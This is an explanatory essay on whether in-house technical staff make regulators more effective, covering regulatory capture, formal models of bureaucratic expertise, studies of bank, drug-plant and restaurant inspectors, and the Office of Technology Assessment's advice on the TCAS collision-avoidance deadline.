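# Does in-house technical expertise make technology regulators more effective?

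## What is in-house technical expertise, and how could it change what a regulator achieves?

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules for private firms. Some regulators decide whether a product may go on sale (premarket review), some inspect mines, factories or banks, and others bring cases against firms they suspect of breaking the law. In-house technical expertise is the technical knowledge of a regulator's own employees. It excludes the knowledge of contractors, advisers, other agencies and the regulated firms, although a regulator may learn a good deal from all of them.

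The employees who matter most here are technologists, meaning people trained or practised in building, testing or studying technology who work on an agency's investigations, reviews or rules. The term covers an engineer who analyses a suspect app, but not the IT staff who maintain the agency's laptops. It also excludes the "digital service" teams that governments set up to improve their own websites and services, such as the United States Digital Service of 2014. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is one of many agencies that have hired technologists for enforcement. The FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024) lists a dozen jurisdictions outside the United States whose agencies had also increased their technical capacity, including Japan, Germany, India and Mexico.

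### What regulators do

A regulator's work on a single matter runs through six tasks, and technical knowledge bears on each of them differently.

A regulator first has to notice that something is wrong. Some agencies wait for complaints or press reports. Others have monitoring authority. *Regulatory Monitors*, a Columbia Law Review article on nineteen large US federal regulators, defines this as the power to collect nonpublic information from firms regularly and without suspicion of wrongdoing. Environmental engineers, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work this way. Competition and consumer protection agencies have less of this power, so their technologists may have to look for problems from the outside, for instance by recording what data an app sends and to whom.

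Next the agency investigates by demanding documents and data, and what it receives depends on what it knows to ask for. In a hypothetical example from the FTC, a technologist helps lawyers investigating a digital platform ask where in the system the firm anonymises personal data, whether it first collects the data in identifiable form, what inputs its pricing algorithms use and where it keeps its decryption keys. A lawyer who asked only whether the platform anonymises data could get a truthful yes without learning whether the firm had first collected it in identifiable form.

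Proving a breach is a separate task, since findings that satisfy an engineer may not satisfy a judge, and the firm will bring its own experts. Technologists then advise on whether to sue, settle, refuse an approval or write a new rule, but commissioners, ministers or other senior officials normally decide. If the agency wins, it must design a remedy that works in the product. For example, an order to delete a data set does little good if copies survive in backups. Finally, the agency has to check that the firm complied, which may mean reading code or logs years later.

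In practice, one person may do several of these jobs. The inspectors and examiners described in *Regulatory Monitors* often find a violation, investigate it and negotiate the settlement themselves. Some can also order an immediate halt to oil drilling or food production.

### Where technologists sit

Agencies can place technologists in three main ways. The first is a central unit, such as the FTC's Office of Technology, which keeps them in one office and lends them to whichever team needs them. According to the FTC, a central unit makes it easier to share good methods, keep a consistent style of work and move skills around as demand changes. The second is to embed technologists in a fixed team of lawyers or other staff. They work with the same colleagues from case to case, and in a division that handles one subject, such as privacy, they can become specialists in it. The third is a hub-and-spoke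 model, which suits agencies with scattered offices. Technologists sit in those offices but are linked to a central hub, so they can work with local staff in person and stay with them over time.

The FTC doesn't recommend a single model, and its list of strengths reflects practitioners' judgement rather than a comparison of results across agencies. The choice of model probably matters most for the early tasks. A technologist who hears of a case only when a lawyer thinks to call the central office may have missed the chance to shape the first demand for documents.

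### Information asymmetry and capture

A firm knows more about its product than its regulator does, and the technologists face this problem wherever they work. Economists call it information asymmetry.

In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the political scientist Nolan McCarty models an extreme case. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn this only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the resulting policy is to what the firm wants. When the agency and the firm want different things, the firm also invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will take over the investment and use it for its own ends. This suggests that a hostile regulator with no knowledge of its own may learn less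 than a friendly one.

Regulatory capture is a different problem, though it can look much the same from outside. A captured regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the industry must have intended that shift and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interests and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

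The law professor Lawrence Baxter, in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, describes forms of capture ranging from plain bribery to "cultural" capture, in which regulators and executives share backgrounds, talk mostly to each other and come to understand the market in the same way. One suspected route to capture is the revolving door, in which people move between a regulator and the firms it regulates.

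Capture also comes in degrees. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same 2014 volume, uses a simple formula to distinguish "weak" capture from "strong". Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify having the regulation. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong if C exceeds B − K − η, and weak if C is below that. In a made-up example with benefits of $100m, costs of $60m and an η of zero, capture that wastes $25m is weak because the public still gains $15m. If capture wastes $45m instead, it is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace the agency. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

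Ignorance and capture need different remedies. A former legislative and regulatory official argued on ProMarket, a website about competition and regulation, that policymakers' ignorance of the right policy and their cognitive biases deserve more attention than economic theories of regulation give them. One well-known defence against capture is to divide oversight of an industry among several agencies, so that a firm has to win over all of them. Moss and Carpenter point out that if McCarty is right about complex industries, dividing oversight may make things worse, because each agency then has less capacity and relies more on industry insiders.

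### The case for expertise, and its conditions

If a regulator's problem is ignorance, in-house experts could help by giving it a source of knowledge that the regulated firm does not control. But there are competing approaches. McCarty's earlier chapter, *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), describes three positions in the debate over finance after the 2007 crisis. Some reformers wanted to restructure the industry, for example by breaking up large banks. Opponents of intervention wanted to leave it mostly alone. A middle group wanted to keep its basic structure and strengthen the agencies that oversee it, and this view largely prevailed in the Dodd-Frank reform. McCarty advises, in a passage Moss and Carpenter quote, that agencies in complex fields develop career paths and education for key staff that depend less on the regulated industry.

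Case studies offer some support for the idea that in-house expertise helps regulators stay independent of industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in work that Moss and Carpenter summarise, compared three US public health agencies with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which has been far less independent of the gun dealers it regulates. The more independent agencies had developed their own scientific and technical expertise. The comparison does not show that their expertise made them independent, because an agency with strong political support may find it easier both to hire scientists and to resist industry.

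Hiring is also only part of the matter, since officials have to learn the job and then stay in it. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, built a formal model of that choice. It has two periods. In each, a legislature sets a range of policies, from −D to D, within which an official may choose, so a larger D means more discretion. The outcome is

y = x + ω,

where x is the official's policy and ω stands for everything else that affects the result. The legislature wants y to be zero. The official can learn ω in advance, at a personal cost c, and so aim the policy accurately. Officials come in two kinds: "zealots" care about policy and would like an outcome somewhat different from the legislature's, while "slackers" care only about material rewards. In the second period, jobs outside government pay better.

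Slackers gain nothing from learning ω, so they never make the effort, and they leave for the better wage. Zealots will make the effort, but only if they expect to use the knowledge for long enough, so they must be able to keep their jobs and the legislature must let them act on what they know. The legislature gives no discretion to an official it knows is uninformed, because it could choose just as well itself. Only two kinds of result are stable, and neither produces neutral experts who simply carry out the legislature's wishes. In one, nobody becomes an expert and the agency does clerical work. In the other, zealots become experts, stay on, and shift policy somewhat toward their own preferences.

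In the model, more secure tenure makes zealots willing to give up more to gain expertise, and better government pay makes experts more likely to stay. Clark and Patty (2020) applied similar reasoning to disasters in *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?* An elected government may want a policy that lowers expertise in the civil service, which leaves it with less expertise to draw on if a disaster comes.

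How far this applies to technologists is debatable. Gailmard and Patty mean knowledge that is worth most inside the agency, such as mastery of its procedures, its records and the details of its policy field. They set aside fully portable skills, because the wider labour market already rewards people for acquiring them. Much of what a software engineer or data scientist knows is portable. But Gailmard and Patty's results hold as long as some of the expertise loses its value when the official leaves, as knowing how to turn an analysis of code into court evidence presumably does.

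Regulators can lose experts whose skills are also useful elsewhere. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled pay and promotion in public agencies and found that the personnel policies that keep motivated experts differ considerably depending on whether their expertise is valuable in the private sector.

### The case against relying on experts

One objection follows from Gailmard and Patty's own model. Experts use their discretion partly for their own ends, so a legislature may reasonably prefer clerks to experts where the subject is predictable or where officials' aims differ greatly from its own.

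Experts may also bring the industry's outlook with them. Moss and Carpenter describe James Kwak's account of regulators who sincerely believe they serve the public best by advancing the industry's agenda. They also describe Luigi Zingales's inquiry into whether special interests can capture academic economists, whose supposedly neutral advice agencies rely on. If a whole profession depends on an industry for work or data, an agency that hires many people from that profession could become more sympathetic to the industry's firms.

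Awrey and Judge argue in *Eastern Medicine for Western Finance* that in modern finance, firms as well as regulators often have only a fraction of the information relevant to their decisions. A regulator that recruits from a firm cannot gain knowledge the firm never had, although staff who can run their own tests might produce some of it.

Simpler rules are an alternative to in-house expertise. Special interests have the most influence where complexity makes regulators depend on industry to understand an issue, and an article in ProMarket argues that the first answer is therefore simplicity. This may be good advice for bank rules, but it helps less where the product itself is complex. Even if a one-line rule bans deceptive claims about how an app uses data, someone still has to find out what the app does.

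### An invented example

This example and the table use invented figures to show how expertise and the willingness to use it combine. Suppose a violation earns a firm $10m and the fine is $40m. The firm pays only if the regulator detects the violation, proves it and then acts on it, so the chance of a fine is those three probabilities multiplied together. The expected fine is that chance times $40m.

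| Regulator | Detect | Prove | Act | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without experts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.12 | $4.8m | Yes |
| With experts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.384 | $15.4m | No |
| With experts, but leaders act on one case in five | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.096 | $3.8m | Yes |

Suppose an agency hires experts who double the chance of detecting a violation and make proof more likely, so that breaking the rules is no longer profitable. If the agency's leaders then act on only one proven case in five, a firm's expected fine is smaller than it was before the agency hired them.

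The firm breaks even when the chance of a fine is 0.25, because a quarter of $40m is $10m. An agency with experts exceeds that chance if its leaders act on a little more than half of the proven cases. For the agency without experts, the chance would be only 0.15 even if its leaders acted on every proven case, so a $40m fine could not deter the firm. If its leaders kept acting on four in five proven cases, the fine would have to be more than $83m.

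The calculation assumes that the firm knows the odds and cares only about money. It also assumes that the leaders' willingness to act is fixed, but a better case file might persuade them to act.

### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

A regulator's outputs are things it does, such as bringing cases, completing reviews and publishing reports. Outcomes are what changes in the world, such as harm, compliance or safety. Outputs and outcomes can move in opposite directions. Imagine 100 firms in the position of the one above, each of which violates whenever violating pays. Without experts, the regulator fines about 12 of the firms, though all 100 violate. Once it has experts, no firm violates, so it has nobody to fine. Anyone who judged the regulator by its fines would conclude that it had stopped working.

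Outcomes are harder to observe, because harms that never happened leave no record. Much of a regulator's work is also hard to observe. *Regulatory Monitors* explains that decisions based on monitoring are largely invisible to the public and often beyond the review of courts. Researchers often have to use outputs instead, and then argue separately that more of a given output means less harm.

Comparing an agency before and after it hires technologists is a misleading test of their effect, because agencies often gain new leaders, money or powers at the same time. The same problem arises with inspectors. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior replaced the agency that regulated offshore drilling with three new ones. It later doubled the number of offshore energy inspectors, according to *Regulatory Monitors*. Any improvement in safety since then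 could be partly due to the inspectors, the new structure or the fright the disaster gave oil companies. Public attention can also change how regulators behave. A study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, as summarised by Moss and Carpenter, found that mine safety regulators were more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. And if an agency hires after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably look better whatever the new staff do.

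A natural experiment can help avoid this problem. It is an event that changes one group but not a similar one, for reasons unrelated to the result under study. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a quirk in a budget formula gives an agency's northern office money for technologists but gives its southern office none. Random checks show that violations fall from 20 to 12 per hundred firms in the north, and from 18 to 15 in the south. Since the south improved without any technologists, something else was probably helping both regions. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one group's change from the other's. Subtracting the south's fall of three from the north's fall of eight gives the estimated effect of the technologists, which is five fewer violations per hundred firms.

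The estimate is sound only if the two offices would have followed the same trend without the hiring. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove that it held in the year of the hiring. The method fails if the northern office also gained a new director that year. It understates the effect if firms that operate in both regions start complying in both once one office can detect their violations.

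Technology regulators are hard to study in this way because a country often has only one agency for a given technology, with a small technical staff and few cases, each unlike the last. Researchers have much more to compare at inspectorates, whose staff make many similar visits to many similar sites.

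## Do better-trained and more experienced inspectors find more and prevent more?

An agency's headcount, experience and technical knowledge tend to change together when it gains or loses inspectors. Headcount limits how many firms the agency can visit and how long each visit can last. Experience is practice in the job, which may mean a long career, many inspections in the past year or earlier visits to the same firm. Technical knowledge means understanding the product or process under inspection, such as how a drug plant sterilises its vials. An agency that hires ten engineers adds to its headcount and technical knowledge, but it may lower its average experience for a year or two.

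### A district that lost its supervisors

The clearest evidence that supervisory staff prevent harm comes from the move of a regional supervisor's office from Little Rock to Dallas. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. The Little Rock office belonged to the bank for the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texas had campaigned for the move since the 1950s, and the national board ordered it in 1983, after Arkansas had lost influence in Congress.

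Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37, including the chief, resigned rather than relocate. Most of those who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two field agents remained, and they divided almost 500 thrifts. Later in the crisis that followed, supervisors normally handled no more than three thrifts each.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment because the thrifts' condition did not influence the decision and the rules stayed the same. They compared federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. They measured risk by the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property loans, land development and construction loans, and subsidiaries that could do business the thrift itself could not. Congress had recently given thrifts more freedom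 to make such investments, and most thrift managers had little experience with them.

After the move, that share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points more once Kandrac and Schlusche allowed for differences in local economies and in the thrifts. These are averages over the period, and by the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7 points. The increase was large relative to the 9.8% of assets that the thrifts had held in such investments at the end of 1982, according to Schlusche and Kandrac's 2018 conference slides. In a 2017 draft, they had put the average rise at up to 5 points. In the published article, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), they again found riskier lending, faster growth and costlier failures.

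At the district's thrifts, reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly as a share of assets compared with thrifts elsewhere. But the rise came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses. A reader who knew to exclude those items would have seen that the district's thrifts had lost about one percentage point of capital relative to the others.

Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, so an oil boom or bust might have changed lending there regardless of supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Neither state produced much oil, and the Arkansas thrifts still took on more risk. Leaving out Texas made almost no difference to the main result. The most persuasive check uses commercial banks, which operated in the same places under different supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche matched each thrift to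 the two most similar banks in its district and ran the same comparison. The estimates for the banks were indistinguishable from zero and about a thousand times smaller than those for the thrifts.

The extra risk also led to failures. Using thrifts in other districts, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated how much each type of risk raised the odds of failure, and concluded that the loss of supervision had raised the odds in the ninth district by about 30%. Outside the district, 26% of thrifts failed, odds of 0.35 to 1. Raising those odds by 30% gives 0.46 to 1, a probability of about 31%. That five-percentage-point difference amounts to roughly 24 extra failures, which cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4bn.

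That cost is rough because it assumes that each of the 24 cost as much as the district's average failure. Resolving failed thrifts there cost 80.7% of their assets, against 15.5% for commercial banks in the same district. Delay was part of the reason for the high cost. The odds that a failed thrift had already been short of the required capital a year earlier were about three times as high in the ninth district as elsewhere.

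At the start of 1986, the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for six weeks. The number of examinations more than tripled from 1985, and staff made over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Risky investment stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived.

The visitors knew how to supervise thrifts but were unfamiliar with the ones in this district. Their success suggests that supervisors with general professional skill can restrain firms they don't know well, if there are enough of them, although Kandrac and Schlusche think that supervisors with local knowledge might have achieved more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the original resignations, because the board sent the visitors in response to the district's troubles, and by then some thrifts may have had little room left to take risks.

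It is harder to tell how much of the damage came from lost headcount and how much from lost expertise. Examiners checked the books for technical compliance and had no authority to judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors assessed the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to correct problems. The resignations hit the supervisors much harder, so the district mostly lost the people who made those assessments. The bank's president had warned before the move that supervision needed skills "not routinely available in any job market", which resembles the agency-specific knowledge in Gailmard and Patty's model. Among the district's examiners, 43% were trainees in 1984, about twice the national share. But examinations per thrift also fell by 28%, and many shrank to visits of less than a day.

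Other studies better isolate the effect of the amount of supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche describe work by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, who used the fact that the largest banks in a region get more of its supervisors' time. Banks that got more attention had fewer delinquent loans, although they held similar reserves against losses. In workplace safety, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that randomly assigned government inspections reduced injuries with no detectable loss of jobs. These results support more inspection but provide little evidence about what an inspector needs to know.

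### Different inspectors, different verdicts

Two inspectors examining the same firm often reach different conclusions, so headcount is not all that matters. By law, federal and state supervisors take turns at fixed intervals at some American banks. Seru, in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, reports that the federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as the state ones. He attributes the gap to the agencies' design and incentives, so it is not evidence that federal staff knew more.

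Strictness can also change how a firm is run. In 2011 the Dodd-Frank reform closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and moved its thrifts to two stricter agencies. Granja and Leuz (2022), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that the new supervisors more often demanded better systems for rating risks and monitoring collateral. Small-business lending by the affected thrifts then rose by roughly 10%, without signs of greater credit risk. The increase was smaller where the new agency's local office already supervised banks with many home loans. Supervisors there may have been less inclined to steer thrifts away from home lending because they knew that business.

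Data from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects factories that make medicines for the US market, can be used to study individual inspectors more closely. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a 2007 draft, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed 14,162 inspections of 3,753 plants by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. An inspection could end with no action, voluntary action or official action. They counted only official action, such as a warning letter, a recall or a court case, as an adverse finding.

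After Macher and colleagues allowed for each plant's products and technology, its last result and the reason for the visit, some FDA investigators were still 30% more likely than the median investigator to make an adverse finding, and others were 20% less likely. The most severe exceeded the average by 44 percentage points. These differences are unlikely to arise simply because the agency sent its toughest investigators to the worst plants. The FDA tries to vary which investigator visits which plant, and large differences remained when the researchers also allowed for fixed differences between the most frequently inspected plants.

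### What training changed

Training explained part of the spread, but some courses raised the likelihood of an adverse finding and others lowered it. Investigators who had taken the FDA's course on industrial sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to make an adverse finding. Those who had taken the course on active pharmaceutical ingredients were about 33 points less likely, and those who had taken a course on inspections before a drug's approval were about 22 points less likely, though the last estimate is less certain. These percentages are estimates from the draft and are best treated as rough. In the published article, *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (2011), Macher and colleagues again concluded that the differences between investigators depended partly on specific training and experience.

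A training course that reduces adverse findings may still have worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of 100 plants have a serious fault. An investigator who knows little about active ingredients reports problems at 12 of the 20 faulty plants, but also at 28 of the 80 sound ones because their processes are unfamiliar, for a total of 40 adverse findings. After the course, the investigator reports problems at 17 of the faulty plants and only 5 of the sound ones. Adverse findings fall from 40 to 22, although the investigator detects more of the faulty plants.

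The FDA data cannot show whether this happened, because they contain no independent record of which plants were at fault. The course might instead have taught investigators to accept the industry's view of its own processes. Macher and colleagues also had no natural experiment in training, and the FDA may have chosen people for the sterilisation course who already worked on the riskiest products or were already strict.

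Training all inspectors does not make them equally strict, either. Florida requires new restaurant inspectors to complete at least 120 hours of training in their first year and existing ones 20 hours a year. Yet *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that the gap between the strictest and the most lenient inspectors was larger than the average number of violations in an inspection, about eight. General training like this may set a minimum standard but still leave much to individual judgement.

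### Practice fades

Recent practice had a large effect in the drug plants. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to make an adverse finding than one who had done five. An investigator who had done fifteen was 24 points more likely than one who had done five, so most of the gain came between five and ten inspections. Inspections from one to two years earlier made no clear difference, though they were associated with fewer adverse findings when the analysis allowed for differences between plants.

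Macher and colleagues suggest that investigators forget. Another possible explanation is that the FDA may give more inspections to the people it considers best at finding faults. But if forgetting is the main reason, years of service are a poor guide to an inspector's current skill, and an expert promoted to a desk job could lose much of their advantage within a year or two.

Losing experienced staff can also reduce how many inspections an agency completes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reports that since November 2021 FDA drug investigators have generally left faster than the agency has hired replacements. Many of those who remain are relatively inexperienced, and the FDA told the GAO that this had limited how many inspections it could complete. The FDA cited travel, pay, workload and insufficient training among the reasons investigators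 left.

### Familiarity with one firm

Experience with the same firm seems to make inspectors less effective. Jin and Lee studied 426,831 inspections of Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. They call an inspector "new" on the first visit to a restaurant, regardless of time in the job. New inspectors reported 27% more violations than returning ones. After allowing for differences in inspectors' personal standards, Jin and Lee estimated that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

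Most of the decline happens between the first and second visits. In one calculation, an inspector reports 0.29 fewer critical violations on the second visit than on the first, about 18% of the average. From the second visit to the third, the number falls by only about 0.01.

Jin and Lee give two explanations. Inspectors look everywhere on a first visit, but on later visits they concentrate on where they found problems before. Restaurants also learn what a particular inspector cares about. If one inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the owner has a reason to scrub the bathroom and neglect the refrigerator. The next inspector may have the opposite priorities.

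Corruption is an unlikely cause of the gap. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount. An owner who wanted to bribe an inspector would also have had good reason to do so on the first visit. The gap also doesn't appear to come from the agency sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. It remained when Jin and Lee looked at changes of inspector that followed local retirements and hiring, which no restaurant controlled.

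Training could bring inspectors' standards closer together, so that restaurants would gain less from catering to a particular inspector. It would do little about inspectors paying less attention after their first visit, which rotation would address more directly. Differing standards and fading attention both mattered in Jin and Lee's simulations.

Diners may have been just as safe when inspectors reported fewer violations. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied an outcome that matters more to the public, product recalls. It linked seven years of FDA inspections of medical device plants to later recalls and modeled the recall hazard, which is roughly the chance of a recall at a given moment. The hazard was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The third-visit figure is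 based on only 171 of the 4,767 inspections.

The online appendices to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* help explain the pattern. Experience at other plants had almost no effect on recalls, so the problem was familiarity with the plant rather than long service. The problem also came from consecutive visits by the same investigator, which made up 73% of repeat visits. When another investigator had inspected the plant in between, the first investigator's return was associated with a recall hazard about 40% lower. A colleague's visit may keep the plant's staff from relaxing while the agency retains somebody who knows the site.

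Investigators familiar with a plant were no less likely to call for official action, but their clean reports became a less reliable sign that the plant would avoid a recall. An agency that tracked only its inspection results might have missed this change. Siemsen told Today's Medical Developments, a trade magazine, that familiarity between managers and a repeat investigator may let a plant relax its standards.

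Ball and colleagues recommend rotating inspectors. According to a press release published on DOTmed, *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), this could lead to 100 fewer recalls a year, a fall of 20%. That figure is a projection, not a trial result. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a firm that looks hard for its own faults may recall more products than a careless one.

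### Why more findings need not mean better regulation

The studies differ in what they compare and in whether they observe outputs or outcomes.

| Study | What differed | What the researchers measured | Output or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Headcount, experience and knowledge together | Risky investment, failures and their cost | Outcome |
| Granja and Leuz | Strictness of the agency | Lending and credit risk | Outcome |
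| Macher and colleagues | Specific courses and recent practice | Adverse findings | Output |
| Jin and Lee | Familiarity with the restaurant | Reported violations | Output |
| Ball and colleagues | Familiarity with the plant | Recalls | Outcome |

Macher and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of technical knowledge, but they measured only an output, not whether harm was prevented. The case that expert staff prevent harm therefore depends largely on the thrift study, which can't separate the loss of expertise from everything else that was lost at the same time.

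A high count of findings can reflect earlier neglect. After the visiting supervisors finished their work in the ninth district in 1986, enforcement actions rose 76% over the previous calendar year. A district with adequate supervision in 1984 and 1985 would probably have needed fewer.

When some inspectors are much stricter than others, the inconsistency itself can do harm. A drug manufacturer that makes a substantial change to its process needs a new inspection, and such inspections more often end in official action. If the next investigator may be much stricter than the last, the firm may prefer to keep an old process, even if a new one would be cheaper and produce better medicine. Both manufacturers and FDA investigators described this behaviour to Macher and colleagues, who cite an estimate that drug makers could save $50bn a year or more if they were less averse to risk, though inconsistent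 inspection is only one possible source of that caution.

Inspectors may also find a problem without preventing it. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. These banks still fail, but early warning can help supervisors to make them recognise their losses and to close the banks before those losses grow. Where staff already foresee problems, more expertise in detecting them may help less than quicker action.

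### From banks and factories to software

The effect found in thrifts probably runs in the same direction outside banking. Firms took more risk when it was profitable and when competent examiners were unlikely to inspect them, and both conditions can arise in other industries. The agency did not have to be excellent to restrain them. Kandrac and Schlusche note, in a passage quoted in Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), that many people considered this supervisor the most ineffectual in the country.

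The size of the effect may differ for technology firms. Thrifts in the 1980s had very little of their own capital at stake, the government insured their depositors, and they had just gained access to risky markets. A software firm with a reputation to protect might respond much less to the loss of a few technologists at its regulator, though a firm whose profits depended on a forbidden use of data might respond as strongly as the thrifts did.

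Inspectors of drug plants and restaurants also have standards to work from. Florida's inspectors use a list of 55 items, and the FDA sets minimum standards in ten areas of manufacturing. But for much software, a technologist must first work out what would count as a fault. That makes technical knowledge more important but also leaves more to individual judgement, so two technologists could disagree even more than two FDA investigators do.

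Headcount may matter less for some software work, because a technologist can write one test and run it on thousands of apps, while a bank supervisor can visit only so many thrifts. Such tests help only with what is visible from outside the firm. Finding out how a firm stores data or what its internal logs contain still takes people and time.

Inspectors' skills are likely to become outdated at least as quickly in software as in drug manufacturing, because the tools and products change faster, so an agency could keep its senior technologists working on active cases. Rotating staff between firms would be harder than it was for the FDA, which had hundreds of drug investigators and thousands of plants. A technology regulator may have only a few people who can follow a large firm's systems, and a replacement might need months to learn them. An easier substitute would be to have a second technologist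 repeat part of the first one's work before seeing the first one's conclusions.

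## What did the Office of Technology Assessment change, and what happened after it closed?

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in September 1995. Unlike bank supervisors and drug investigators, who can act on what they find, the Office could only report its findings and advise legislators. Its record is therefore evidence about expert advice and only indirectly about enforcement. It is still relevant because legislators set many of the duties and deadlines that regulators must meet, and at least one piece of the Office's advice ended up in a safety rule.

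### How the Office worked

In the 1960s members of Congress had to decide on missile defences, a supersonic airliner and a Moon programme, often relying on testimony from people seeking funding for them. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created the Office more because it wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch than because it worried about technology's side effects. Opponents called the idea "technology harassment" and suspected it was a disguised form of regulation. Its sponsors replied that the Office would provide information but not make policy.

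A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office. Most studies began with a request from a committee chair. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2004), a history of the Office, reports that the committee's senior minority member also had to agree. If the board approved a study, a small staff team consulted an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, reviewed the evidence and wrote a report that set out options without recommending one. A study typically took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars.

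Congress capped the Office's permanent staff at 143 from 1985, though contractors seem to have brought the total to about 200 in the early 1990s. The Office's budget peaked at $21.3m in the 1995 fiscal year, or about $33m in 2019 dollars. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

Congress had expected contractors to write the reports while a few employees coordinated them. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that congressional staff found the contractors' reports too abstract, so the Office's own employees took over the writing. A former employee told The New Atlantis that recruits with a purely scientific background often left within months because they disliked the messiness of policy. The law barred the Office from running laboratories or test facilities,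 so its experts judged other people's evidence.

In the early years, board members placed their own aides on the staff. A Republican resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". The second director, Russell Peterson, took control of hiring and stopped board members from placing their aides. He also drew up a list of long-range topics for the Office to study, which annoyed committee chairs who wanted their own requests answered first. He left in 1979 after less than a year and a half.

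### What three reports changed

The Office's best-documented effect concerns TCAS II, a device that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. In 1987 Congress ordered airlines to fit it to every airliner with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991. A Senate subcommittee later asked the Office whether the industry could meet that deadline. The Office held a workshop on 12 January 1989 with airlines, manufacturers, pilots and officials of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator. It published its report the next month.

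The Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989) reported that no more than two airliners with TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, had ever flown at the same time. Nobody could yet know how pilots, air traffic controllers and the system would interact in busy airspace. Rushing the installation would also take mechanics away from other safety work, such as inspecting ageing aircraft. The Office suggested that Congress consider a later final deadline, with 15% to 30% of the fleet still equipped by December 1990 and a structured evaluation during the first year.

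In December 1989 a new law allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to extend the deadline by up to two years. The final rule required larger US airlines to equip 20% of their aircraft by the end of 1990, 50% by the end of 1991 and all of them by the end of 1993. The FAA stated in *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) that it had used the Office's recommendation to arrive at the 20% figure and was following the Office's report in running an evaluation programme.

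This is stronger evidence than praise from a former employee, but others also saw the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (1989) had already told Congress that one of the law's earlier deadlines, for certifying the equipment, was extremely difficult to meet. An engineering paper, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program* (1990), also notes concern about large-scale installation before and after the original rule. Congress might therefore have extended the deadline anyway, but the early 20% target and the evaluation are easier to credit to the Office.

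By 1992 about 70% of the nation's airliners had the device, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1992). The effect on safety is unknown. The FAA expected the device and a related rule to prevent two to seven midair collisions over 15 years, but it could not estimate how much the delay would reduce safety or how much the evaluation would improve it.

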